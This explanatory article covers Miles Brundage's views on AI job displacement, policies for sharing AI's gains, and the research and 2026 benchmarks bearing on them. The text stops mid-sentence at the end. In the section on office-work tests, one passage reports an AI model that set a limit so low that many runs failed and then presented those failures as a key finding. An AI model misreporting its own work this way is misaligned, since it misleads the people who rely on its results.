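# Miles Brundage on AI's economic impacts and policies for sharing its gains

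## Who is Miles Brundage, and what economic research lies behind these views?

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to October 2024 and now runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. He argues that AI will soon put many people out of work, that it could also create enough wealth for everyone to retire early, and that governments have prepared for neither. He is not an economist by training. Colleagues at OpenAI did most of the economic measurement related to these views, and his own contribution is largely a short workshop paper from 2015 and passages in later essays and interviews.

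### Career and terms

Brundage studied political science at George Washington University, worked at the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research, earned a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, and then held a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. These details come from IFP's *Miles Brundage*, his profile at the Institute for Progress, a think tank where he is a non-resident senior fellow. At OpenAI he began as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research and finished as senior advisor for AGI readiness, counselling the executives and the board. Fortune (2026) reported that he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. He is executive director of AVERI, which wants outside auditors to examine the most advanced AI systems and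 their developers.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Brundage uses the term with some reluctance. In his October 2024 essay *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he calls it "an overloaded phrase" that suggests a single threshold, and he prefers to think in levels. "AGI readiness" is his shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. It covers both a company's ability to handle what it builds and the world's ability to manage the results, including by regulating the company. At the time, he judged that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready. He treated whether they were on course to be ready in time as a separate question, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems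 turn out to be.

### The 2015 paper on work and leisure

Brundage was writing about AI and employment well before he joined OpenAI. *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (2015), a paper he wrote at Arizona State for a workshop on AI and ethics, takes its title from a 1930 essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Brundage notes that Keynes forecast economic growth impressively well but wrongly expected people in developed countries to work far fewer hours as they grew richer. To explain this, Brundage cites three reasons from the Skidelskys' 2012 study of the essay: people enjoy some kinds of work, social and economic pressures push them to work, and human desires are insatiable. None of these reasons is about technology, which gives reason to doubt that better machines will bring leisure by themselves. This may be why Brundage's later remarks on early retirement come with conditions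 about policy and culture.

By 2015, other commentators were predicting that this time would be different, and that working hours or the share of people able to find paid work would shrink within decades. Brundage did not take a position on this. He cited a survey in which AI researchers expected substantial progress within half a century, and concluded that the field should help society think about the consequences in advance.

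Much of the paper concerns choices that AI researchers make, often without seeing them as social choices. One is whether to build machines that replace people or complement them. Brundage cites Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who wanted governments to encourage complementary technology because they expected it to spread income more fairly than an economy in which ever fewer people work. Nicholas Carr argued that people learn judgement by doing the more basic parts of a job, so a machine that takes over those parts also erodes the expertise it was supposed to leave alone. On the other side, Nils Nilsson argued that some tasks people want machines to do require broad, human-like intelligence. Brundage left the dispute open, but suggested that more intelligent computers might also be easier to use, in which case the two kinds of research could have much the same social effects.

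Researchers also choose where to apply AI. Brundage mentions elder care, manufacturing and sustainability as areas many people want to automate, and the use of deadly force in war as one many want to leave to humans. He also describes an indirect effect on jobs. When AI reduces the labour needed to make something, its price tends to fall, leaving consumers and investors with more money, and their spending can support new jobs or whole new industries. Brundage notes in passing that people must still be employable after the innovation, and his later disagreement with more relaxed forecasters is largely about this condition. AI could widen inequality if the rich and powerful monopolise it, or narrow it if cheap, usable tools reach people who are short of time and money.

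Brundage wanted researchers to engage the public by telling people what they need to know to plan their lives, such as how likely a given job is to be automated and when, and by letting public values influence what they build. His model was the consensus conference, in which lay citizens question experts and debate the issues with them. The Danish Board of Technology had run these conferences for decades.

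The paper ends with a call for a theory of progress in AI. Forecasters at the time disagreed about which jobs were safe partly because they had different ideas about the technology. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne looked at what robots still did badly, such as social communication, perception and dexterity. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. Others extrapolated from early laboratory results. Brundage was not always sure whether such theories matched the views of AI experts or were useful for prediction. He added that nobody had yet systematically compared them with what AI textbooks teach about the settings that make a capable machine hard to design, such as those the machine can only partly observe. He wanted a model, or a family of models, that could generate scenarios, reflect the variety of research traditions and show the effects of different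 policies, such as a different split of government research money. He cared more about finding ways to influence the future than about predicting it.

There is no discussion of redistribution, meaning taxes on income or wealth that the state pays out to other people. Welfare policy appears once, as something that might need to differ depending on whether human-level AI is 20 or 80 years away. The remedies Brundage did discuss (research goals, applications, openness, public funding of science) all act on the technology before anyone earns anything from it. He also said he had not discussed what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the "political problem" of a post-work world, the danger of an idle and ignorant public kept quiet with bread and circuses. By 2024 he was writing about both subjects, asking questions about taxing AI and warning that a careless move away from work could bring stagnation.

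### Measuring AI's economic effects at OpenAI

In March 2022, OpenAI began the measurement that Brundage had called for in 2015. *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* (2022), by Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin, Gillian Hadfield, Tyna Eloundou and Emily Eisner, proposed studying Codex, a version of the language model GPT-3 with extra training on computer code. Codex wrote working code for 28.8% of a set of test problems, so nobody expected it to upset the labour market. The aim was to develop methods on a weak system that could later be used on stronger ones. Brundage was not an author but is among those thanked for comments on drafts.

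Manning and colleagues listed six outcomes to track. They classed productivity, employment and skill development as direct effects, and competition between firms, consumer prices and economic inequality as indirect ones, because researchers would usually need to know the direct effects before they could estimate the indirect ones. They hoped to assign Codex at random to workers, teams or firms and compare results, follow companies over time, and track changes in the skills sought in job advertisements. They acknowledged that they would need several hundred firms to isolate an effect on competition.

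The findings were meant to inform whether, when and how a developer releases a system, how it designs the next one, and what governments do. This made economic harm part of AI safety. Manning and colleagues wrote of "socio-economic safety", and counted a sudden fall in demand for labour among the risks a developer should assess before release. They also said that Codex might reduce demand for entry-level programmers while increasing it for senior engineers.

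The better-known study, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), came a year later and estimated how much American work large language models could speed up. "GPTs" in the title refers to both the "generative pre-trained transformers" behind ChatGPT and "general-purpose technologies" such as the steam engine. Brundage was not among its four authors, who were Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania.

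They started from O\*NET, a database that breaks 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the model GPT-4 sorted the work into three classes:

- E0, no exposure: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a language model on its own could cut the time by at least half with no loss of quality.
- E2, exposure through software: a language model alone would not save that much time, but additional software built on top of it could.

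The researchers computed three scores for every occupation from the share of its tasks in each class. The lowest, α, is the E1 share alone. The middle one, β, is E1 + 0.5 × E2, and the highest, ζ, is E1 + E2. An imaginary job with ten equally weighted tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, would score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

On the middle score, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure varies greatly with the definition of exposure. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to language models alone, and as many as 49% had half or more exposed when all the software that might be built was counted in full. The 19% figure therefore depends heavily on giving half weight to tools that in many cases did not yet exist. Exposure also tended to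 rise with pay, contrary to the older view that automation first affects routine, badly paid work.

The ratings of direct exposure are less reliable than the 81% agreement between humans and GPT-4 suggests. Both put only about 15% of tasks in that class, and two raters labeling at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was a weak 0.22. It rises to 0.65 for the broadest score, where agreement (82%) is far above chance, so the study is more reliable on which tasks language models might eventually affect than on which ones they could already speed up. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and the method gave barbers a fairly high score.

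Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a potential saving of time, whether it helps workers or displaces them, so none of these numbers is a forecast of job losses. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may take on more clients, charge less or lose a junior colleague, and the exposure score is the same in each case. The researchers did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and warned that law, habit and the need for human oversight could all hold back adoption. A job may also involve more than its listed tasks.

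Both works are dated, since Codex has long been superseded and the raters of 2023 had in mind models of the GPT-3.5 generation, which were far weaker than those of 2026. Economists have since moved from asking what AI could do to studying what has happened to workers. In October 2025, for example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reported that within the same firms, entry-level hiring in AI-exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs, and only after language models had spread. This resembles the pattern Manning and colleagues had wondered about for programmers, though researchers still dispute how much of such gaps AI explains. In this research, economists still use exposure scores, mainly to decide which occupations to compare.

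### The departure and the dispute over OpenAI's research

By 2024 OpenAI's Economic Research team, under Mishkin, was part of the AGI Readiness group that Brundage led. He was therefore its senior manager for a time, but he should be credited with little more than what the IFP profile says, that he "advised research on" the economic impacts of AI. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI broke the group up. The economists moved to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the other staff went to various teams. Fortune (2024) read the change as a further sign of OpenAI's shifting focus on safety, after around half of its safety staff had left.

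Brundage's own explanation for leaving OpenAI was milder, and he did not accuse the company of suppressing economic findings. He gave three reasons, which he declined to rank. One was that he lacked time for research he thought important and found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its output. He considered some limits on publication reasonable in industry, and had helped write OpenAI's, but "for me the constraints have become too much". Another was that he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, since people rightly distrust policy ideas from companies with money at stake. The third was that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

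That accusation came later, from a member of the economic research team. WIRED reported in December 2025 that this person had quit, alleging that the team's work was drifting into advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring a chief economist. This does not really answer the accusation, because a team can study more subjects and still feel pressure over its conclusions. But the accusation concerns a team that had changed managers a year earlier, and it should not be taken as one of Brundage's reasons for leaving.

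On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced an Economic Research Exchange, which lets selected outside researchers use its tools and data for agreed projects on workers, firms and the wider economy. It had named a first group by early August. OpenAI (2026) promises "credible, independent evidence". In its March 2022 call for collaborators, OpenAI (2022) had already argued that AI developers should support external researchers and not keep such work in-house. The Exchange could produce valuable studies, since few others can see how people use ChatGPT at work. But OpenAI selects the projects and controls the data, and the terms include "review processes", so how independent the results are will depend on whether researchers can publish findings the company dislikes.

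### The decision not to specialise in economics

Brundage did not become an economic researcher once he was free to publish. His departure essay had listed the economic impacts of AI among six subjects he might take up. On 15 February 2025 he published *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, which lists five subjects he would leave to others: making people grasp how fast AI is advancing, rules and infrastructure for AI agents, economic impacts, a transatlantic deal over the EU's AI Act, and public understanding of how to use AI. He thought his skills and knowledge suited other problems better, though he might still advise on these. In the section on economic impacts, he still says he is "quite confident" of job losses in the many millions. He asks for forecasts of where disruption will strike first, work on policy solutions, and a debate about what paid employment,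 education and leisure should eventually look like.

Since then, Brundage has focused on other subjects. Between that post and 19 June 2025, the titles on his Substack concern the security of AI models, private governance, international competition and the safety practices of AI companies. In 2026 he turned mainly to auditing. That April, Alan Rozenshtein interviewed him for *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, about weaknesses in state AI laws and the case for auditing whole companies instead of single models. *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, a 2026 profile from the research training programme MATS, lists his fields as policy and governance, technical AI governance, forecasting and strategy, and structural risk and societal dynamics. The last two could include the economy, but he has not made it his speciality.

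## Why would being ready for advanced AI require economic policy?

Brundage left economic research to others, but he counts economic policy as part of being ready for advanced AI. His reasons are scattered across a 2019 paper, a 2023 scorecard and two later essays. He argues that mass job loss could destabilise governments, that markets will not spread AI's benefits by themselves, that developers who expect to share in the gains will take more care, and that governments act only when they see a problem as urgent.

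### Job loss and political stability

The stability argument dates from May 2023, when Brundage graded the world on six areas of AI policy in *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance*. The grades are his forecasts of how each area would look in retrospect if current trends continued. He assumed that AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive sometime that decade, and averaged over a range of possibilities. He said he would probably never give an A, because he wanted people to keep looking for gaps.

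Shared understanding of what is at stake got the highest grade, a B-. Regulation got a C+ and technical tools for safety and oversight got a C-. Public influence over AI companies got a D+, as did efforts to steer AI towards beneficial and defensive uses. The only F went to societal resilience, a society's ability to absorb the shocks AI brings.

That F covers two different problems, deception and AI's economic effects. Deepfakes and voice scams were already spreading, and Brundage thought labelling AI content was a game of whack-a-mole. On the economy, he wrote that the politics of AI job displacement was "about to blow up" and that policymakers, and even most people in AI, did not appreciate how badly. He wanted stronger safety nets and a start on sharing AI's gains worldwide. Because both problems share one grade, it is hard to tell how much of the F is about jobs. When he explains why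 success is possible, he mentions only ways of telling humans from machines and does not say whether governments could build the safety nets in time.

Brundage's list of dangers includes civil wars and the toppling of legitimate governments, "due to economic churn and political misuse of generative AI". He was worried about the combination of job loss and AI propaganda, but gave no evidence for the link. By February 2025 he put it more mildly, saying that unemployment does severe harm in itself and will affect "the larger political situation around AI".

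*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, brings together some of the missing evidence on how unemployment affects voting. Recent American estimates suggest that when unemployment rises by one percentage point, the president's party loses about one point of the vote. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that such swings are much larger than the number of people directly affected could explain, and later research suggests that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. The essay predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two points and the public blames AI, though it describes this threshold as arbitrary. The estimates also come mostly from periods when jobs and growth fell together, whereas AI might destroy jobs during a boom.

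All this is evidence that job loss leads people to vote governments out, which is how democracy is meant to work. There is much weaker evidence that it brings down legitimate governments, so Brundage's fear is more convincing as a forecast of political turbulence than of collapse. The essay's closest parallel is the Industrial Revolution, when political adjustment took most of a century and included Chartism (a British working-class movement for the vote), new socialist parties and several revolutions or near-revolutions. But displaced workers in today's democracies already have the vote the Chartists wanted.

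Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that replacing human labour could gradually weaken the influence people have through taking part in the economy. Governments might then survive but have less reason to listen to the public.

### Whether the politics of AI jobs "blew up"

By late 2026 AI had become an election issue, but mainly because of data centres. In the November midterms, opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities opposed building a data centre nearby. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, while well-funded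 pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

A Republican polling firm found that only 1% of respondents said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option, although respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy. Some of those worried about the economy may have had AI in mind, but we can't tell how many from these figures. The data-centre votes are also weak evidence of concern about jobs, since people may object to a large building near their homes whatever it is for.

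There is more sign of change in Congress. The May 2026 essay found no state or federal bill that addressed displacement on the scale AI executives were predicting, but several appeared within months:

- In August, Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI. It would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
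- In September, Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposed a federal trust fund for workers, with money from the companies that benefit most from AI.
- In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the jobless rate reaches 8.5%. The current standard is up to 26 weeks, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

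All three sponsors are Democrats, who were then in the minority in both chambers, but Republicans may take up the issue too. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that strategists in both parties see AI job loss as a wedge issue, because Democrats can tie it to Republicans' links with Silicon Valley and Republicans can fit it into their economic populism.

Brundage was right that policymakers were unprepared, but "about to" was premature. Bills of this kind took more than three years to appear, and the widespread unemployment that would give them force has not yet happened.

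### Why markets might not spread the benefits

In an October 2024 essay, Brundage argues that AI will not automatically benefit everyone. He attributes this to collective action problems, unpriced harms and unequal starting positions, but does not elaborate.

A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain from some effort but each does better by leaving it to others. A firm that retrains its staff may lose them to a rival that spent nothing on training. Unpriced harms are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A company that automates its call centre counts the wages it saves, but not the cost of benefits for its former staff or the lost trade in local shops. Unequal starting positions matter even where markets work well, because people with money and good digital access can make more use of AI. Brundage's example is the gap between free and paying users. GPT-4o was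 briefly OpenAI's best model for both, but companies then began selling extra computing time to those willing to pay, and he feared a world of "cognitive haves and have-nots".

The argument from unpriced harms is weaker than it looks, because economists do not usually count a lost job as a market failure. The worker's loss can be someone else's gain through higher profits or lower prices, so the case for compensating the worker rests mainly on fairness. Harms to the public, such as unrest or higher welfare spending, are better examples of what Brundage means.

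Brundage compares AI with electricity and railways, where he says corporate and government policies also determined who benefited. The comparison works best for computing power. In 2023 he had described AI as "non-excludable/non-rival once created", meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. That is true of published models, but running them takes chips, which someone has to pay for and a supplier can refuse to provide.

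Brundage's point about distribution holds even if AI leads to more jobs in total. Some optimists think no policy is needed because they expect markets to create more jobs than AI destroys, as they did with earlier technologies. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, cites the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan as holding this view, which rests partly on the spending effect that Brundage described in 2015. But Tawil also points to telephone operators in the 1930s and to manufacturing workers who faced Chinese competition, many of whom struggled to find new jobs and had worse lives as a result.

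### Shared gains and the race between developers

The oldest argument is about cooperation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. When one company cuts its testing to get ahead, its rivals do the same to keep up, and they all end up in much the same position but with riskier systems. The paper includes joblessness among the social harms that responsible developers should try to limit.

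A company takes care, in their model, if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability it gives to its rival also taking care. The company earns a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is hasty and d if both are hasty. Care therefore becomes more attractive as trust (p) rises, as a and b rise, or as c and d fall.

The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper. Developers A and B each choose care or haste, and in the last column the winner of the race gives the loser 3.

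| Choices | Payoffs to A and B | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| A hasty, B careful | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| A careful, B hasty | 2 and 8 | 5 and 5 |
| Both hasty | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Without the payment, each developer earns more by being hasty, whatever the other does. Haste earns it 8 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 3 instead of 2 against a hasty one. Both therefore choose haste and earn 3 each, half of what they would have earned if both had been careful. With the payment, being careful earns a developer 6 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a hasty one, so both choose care. The payment doesn't change their average earnings when they make the same choice, because each is equally likely to win and the payments cancel out.

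The example assumes that there are only two developers, that they know the payoffs and can agree who has won, and that a smaller prize does not change how hard they work. Above all, it assumes that both believe the winner will pay. If they think there is only a 50% chance of payment, a lone hasty developer expects 6.5, more than the 6 it would get by being careful. Its careful rival expects 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by being hasty too. Each developer therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. Askell and colleagues note that in games like this, more trust in a rival makes a company less inclined to cooperate. In this example, being careful is the better response to a careful rival only if the chance of payment is above two thirds.

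A company that has won a huge lead would have good reason to break such a promise. Brundage's 2024 essay describes the same problem with safety, where companies cut corners because they cannot check what their rivals are doing or because they expect those rivals to change their minds later. A binding contract or a tax would be more credible than a pledge.

Another drawback of a tax here is that it pays the public, not the losing developer. If a lone hasty winner had to give its 3 to the public, it would keep 5, and would no longer do better by being hasty against a careful rival. But the careful loser would still have only 2, and could get 3 by being hasty too. Each developer would then do best to copy the other, so the outcome would depend on whether they trusted each other to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models an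 agreement under which the winner gives much of its windfall to good causes, and finds that this makes losing less bad and so encourages safer development. That seems plausible only if the losing firms care about what the money achieves.

The 2019 paper offers little support for redistribution. Its term "shared upside" means that companies gain more when they all take care, not that anyone divides the profits. It suggests only in a one-sentence footnote that agreements to distribute the winnings could help.

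More recent work does support the idea that the prize matters. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest. Competition for commercial leadership explains 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe if a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. These figures are illustrative, and Gan set the labs' sensitivity to the prize so that they would race at an assumed speed.

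Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but in the model it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from speeding up. If that is right, the audits Brundage now campaigns for could make development safer without removing the incentive to hurry.

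### Whether economic policy can wait

Brundage used to tell effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good, that forecasting when AI would reach certain abilities was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies were much the same whatever the date. In October 2024 he said he had changed his mind, because most policymakers will not act unless they think a situation is urgent. He cited COVID, which came after many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

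This leaves much of his earlier view intact. A better safety net may be worth having whether mass job loss is three years away or fifteen, but a legislature is more likely to fund one if the forecast is three years. In February 2025 Brundage went further and suggested that the biggest bottleneck in AI policy might be how few people truly grasp the urgency.

Knowing that action is urgent is not enough to decide what to do, however. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for action on AI's social and economic effects. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, quotes one signatory, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz, who thought the statement was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow.

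One argument for waiting is that change may be slow. Tawil describes a "patient" group of researchers who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because it is still unreliable and firms are slow to reorganise. Brundage's own comparison with electricity supports their view, since factories took more than forty years to make the most of it. Acting early can also waste money. The benefits of one large American retraining programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. A government that commits to one economic future may also prepare for the wrong one. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider several combinations of faster growth, job displacement, greater inequality and a larger share of income for owners of capital.

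*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that lasting social contracts come from bargaining by the people affected, and that AI companies cannot legitimately write one for a public that has not yet decided what it wants. It recommends that the companies concentrate on measuring what is happening. A bipartisan pair of senators has also pushed for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

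The usual reply is that some preparation makes sense in any of these futures. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty doesn't justify failing to help workers now. Tawil recommends better data and trials of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Most of the patient group also accept that governments should prepare in case adoption speeds up. Even the May 2026 essay, which opposes radical policies for now, recommends that experts draft and test alternatives in advance, because a government in a crisis will use whatever ideas are available.

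It also proposes measures that take effect only when unemployment reaches a set level. Wyden's bill works this way, which answers much of the case for waiting, since the extra benefits cost nothing if the jobs do not disappear. But such measures can start too late. If unemployment rose from 5% to 7%, the two-point rise that the essay expects to cause a backlash, Wyden's longer benefits would still not have begun. The headline unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work and does not show when people take worse-paid jobs.

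## How many jobs does Brundage expect AI to displace, and how soon?

Brundage expects AI to eliminate "many millions" of jobs within a few years, but he has not given an exact number or deadline. His other forecasts concern what AI will be able to do and how fast those abilities will spread. Evidence from 2026 supports those forecasts better than the one about jobs.

### The forecasts

In his October 2024 essay on leaving OpenAI, Brundage predicted a period in which tasks people can do remotely would be easier to automate than other work. This period would come before the growth that might let everyone retire early, and he worried about people during it "who desperately want work".

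In late 2024, Brundage said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that within a few years AI would be able to do nearly anything a person can do remotely on a computer. This forecast is about AI's abilities, and it could come true even if no employer used AI to replace anyone.

Brundage made the forecast about jobs in February 2025, in the post about subjects he would leave to others. He said how confident he was and acknowledged that some people disagreed, and that others expected displaced workers to find new jobs quickly, but he declined to argue the case there. He wanted people to forecast "disruption hot spots" and gave call-centre workers in developing countries as an example, though he thought there were probably many others, including in the United States. Call centres are an obvious candidate because the work consists of speech and text, much of it follows a script, and foreign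 clients buy it under contracts they can end.

Many people in the industry share his view. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that people who build AI expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, while people who study labour markets do not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been more specific than Brundage, saying in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

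### Can AI do remote work yet?

The closest test of the *Hard Fork* forecast is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index came out, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest figure is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes this figure from Anthropic's published comparisons, which put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 20.8%.

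The projects are substantial. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours and a default budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so freelancers can't count on long projects being safer. Results are also hard to check. On an architectural project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. An automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% across the index, almost three times the 6.3% it got from human evaluators.

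A rate of 41% does not mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI can do all the work of a profession. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what those clients want and deal with complaints.

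Tests on ordinary office work are less favourable to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a person would have had to correct or reject every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard for employees.

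These results slightly understate what AI can do, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on several-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting.

By December 2026, AI could not yet do nearly everything that people do remotely. But the forecast was only about two years old, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest AI is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Brundage's forecast is not yet due, but it looks on course.

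His prediction that remote tasks would come first also looks right so far. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling two robot arms, but the test was in simulation, which is a long way from robots doing physical jobs.

### How fast AI abilities spread between developers

If one company builds an AI that can do remote work, the effect on jobs depends partly on how many others can offer the same thing. Brundage discusses how such capabilities spread in a June 2025 essay, *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, but does not apply the idea to employment.

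Brundage compares AI to a liquid because it comes in adjustable amounts and tends to leak. A customer can pay for a model to think longer before it answers, and a company can run more or fewer copies as demand changes. AI capabilities leak when developers train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one. Whether AI is "human-level" therefore depends on which people it is compared with, on which tasks, and on how much the customer will pay. He concludes that nobody should wait for a definite moment when AGI arrives, or expect one company or country to have a monopoly on it.

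If he is right, AI will replace workers at different times, taking over each task once it can do the work well enough for less than a person costs. Call-centre workers in developing countries have some protection because AI has to undercut their low wages. But the price of a given level of AI ability is falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models that were better and cheaper to use than the previous versions.

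Ideas about AI spread easily. OpenAI disclosed very little about the workings of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, a few months later. Brundage thinks a talented team can often reproduce a result once it knows that the result is possible and roughly how it was achieved. Hardware spreads more slowly. He estimates that training a particular system takes dozens to thousands of ideas, whereas building the hardware requires getting millions or billions of them right. China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chip manufacturing and is still behind. Someone who stole o1 could run it, but not on OpenAI's scale.

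Brundage wants society to plan for AI to spread quickly and to start "AI-proofing" itself. His main concern is that dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, will reach people who are not restrained by the leading companies' safeguards.

The record of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, supports him. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October the best open-weight models scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. They also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, with Google close behind, which fits Brundage's doubts about a monopoly. The practical lag may be longer, because the estimate relies on benchmark scores and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, but this forecast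 has still held up better than his others.

### Why employers may be slower than developers

The liquid essay is about capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from one developer to others and to potential users. It does not show how quickly firms will adopt AI in their work. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor say they expect adoption to take much longer.

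Their use of "diffusion" can confuse readers, because they mean the spread of useful tools through society, which is closer to adoption. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, which means reorganising work around the technology. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering.

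He gives the history of electricity as a reason. Factory owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, and gained little. They benefited once they moved power to wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which also meant changing how they trained and hired workers.

Unreliable AI causes further delay. If an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always succeeds at the same tasks, a firm can safely give it those tasks, but if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose dramatically.

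He also argues that speeding up one part of a job saves less labour than people expect. By his estimate, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and nothing else changes, the time needed falls to

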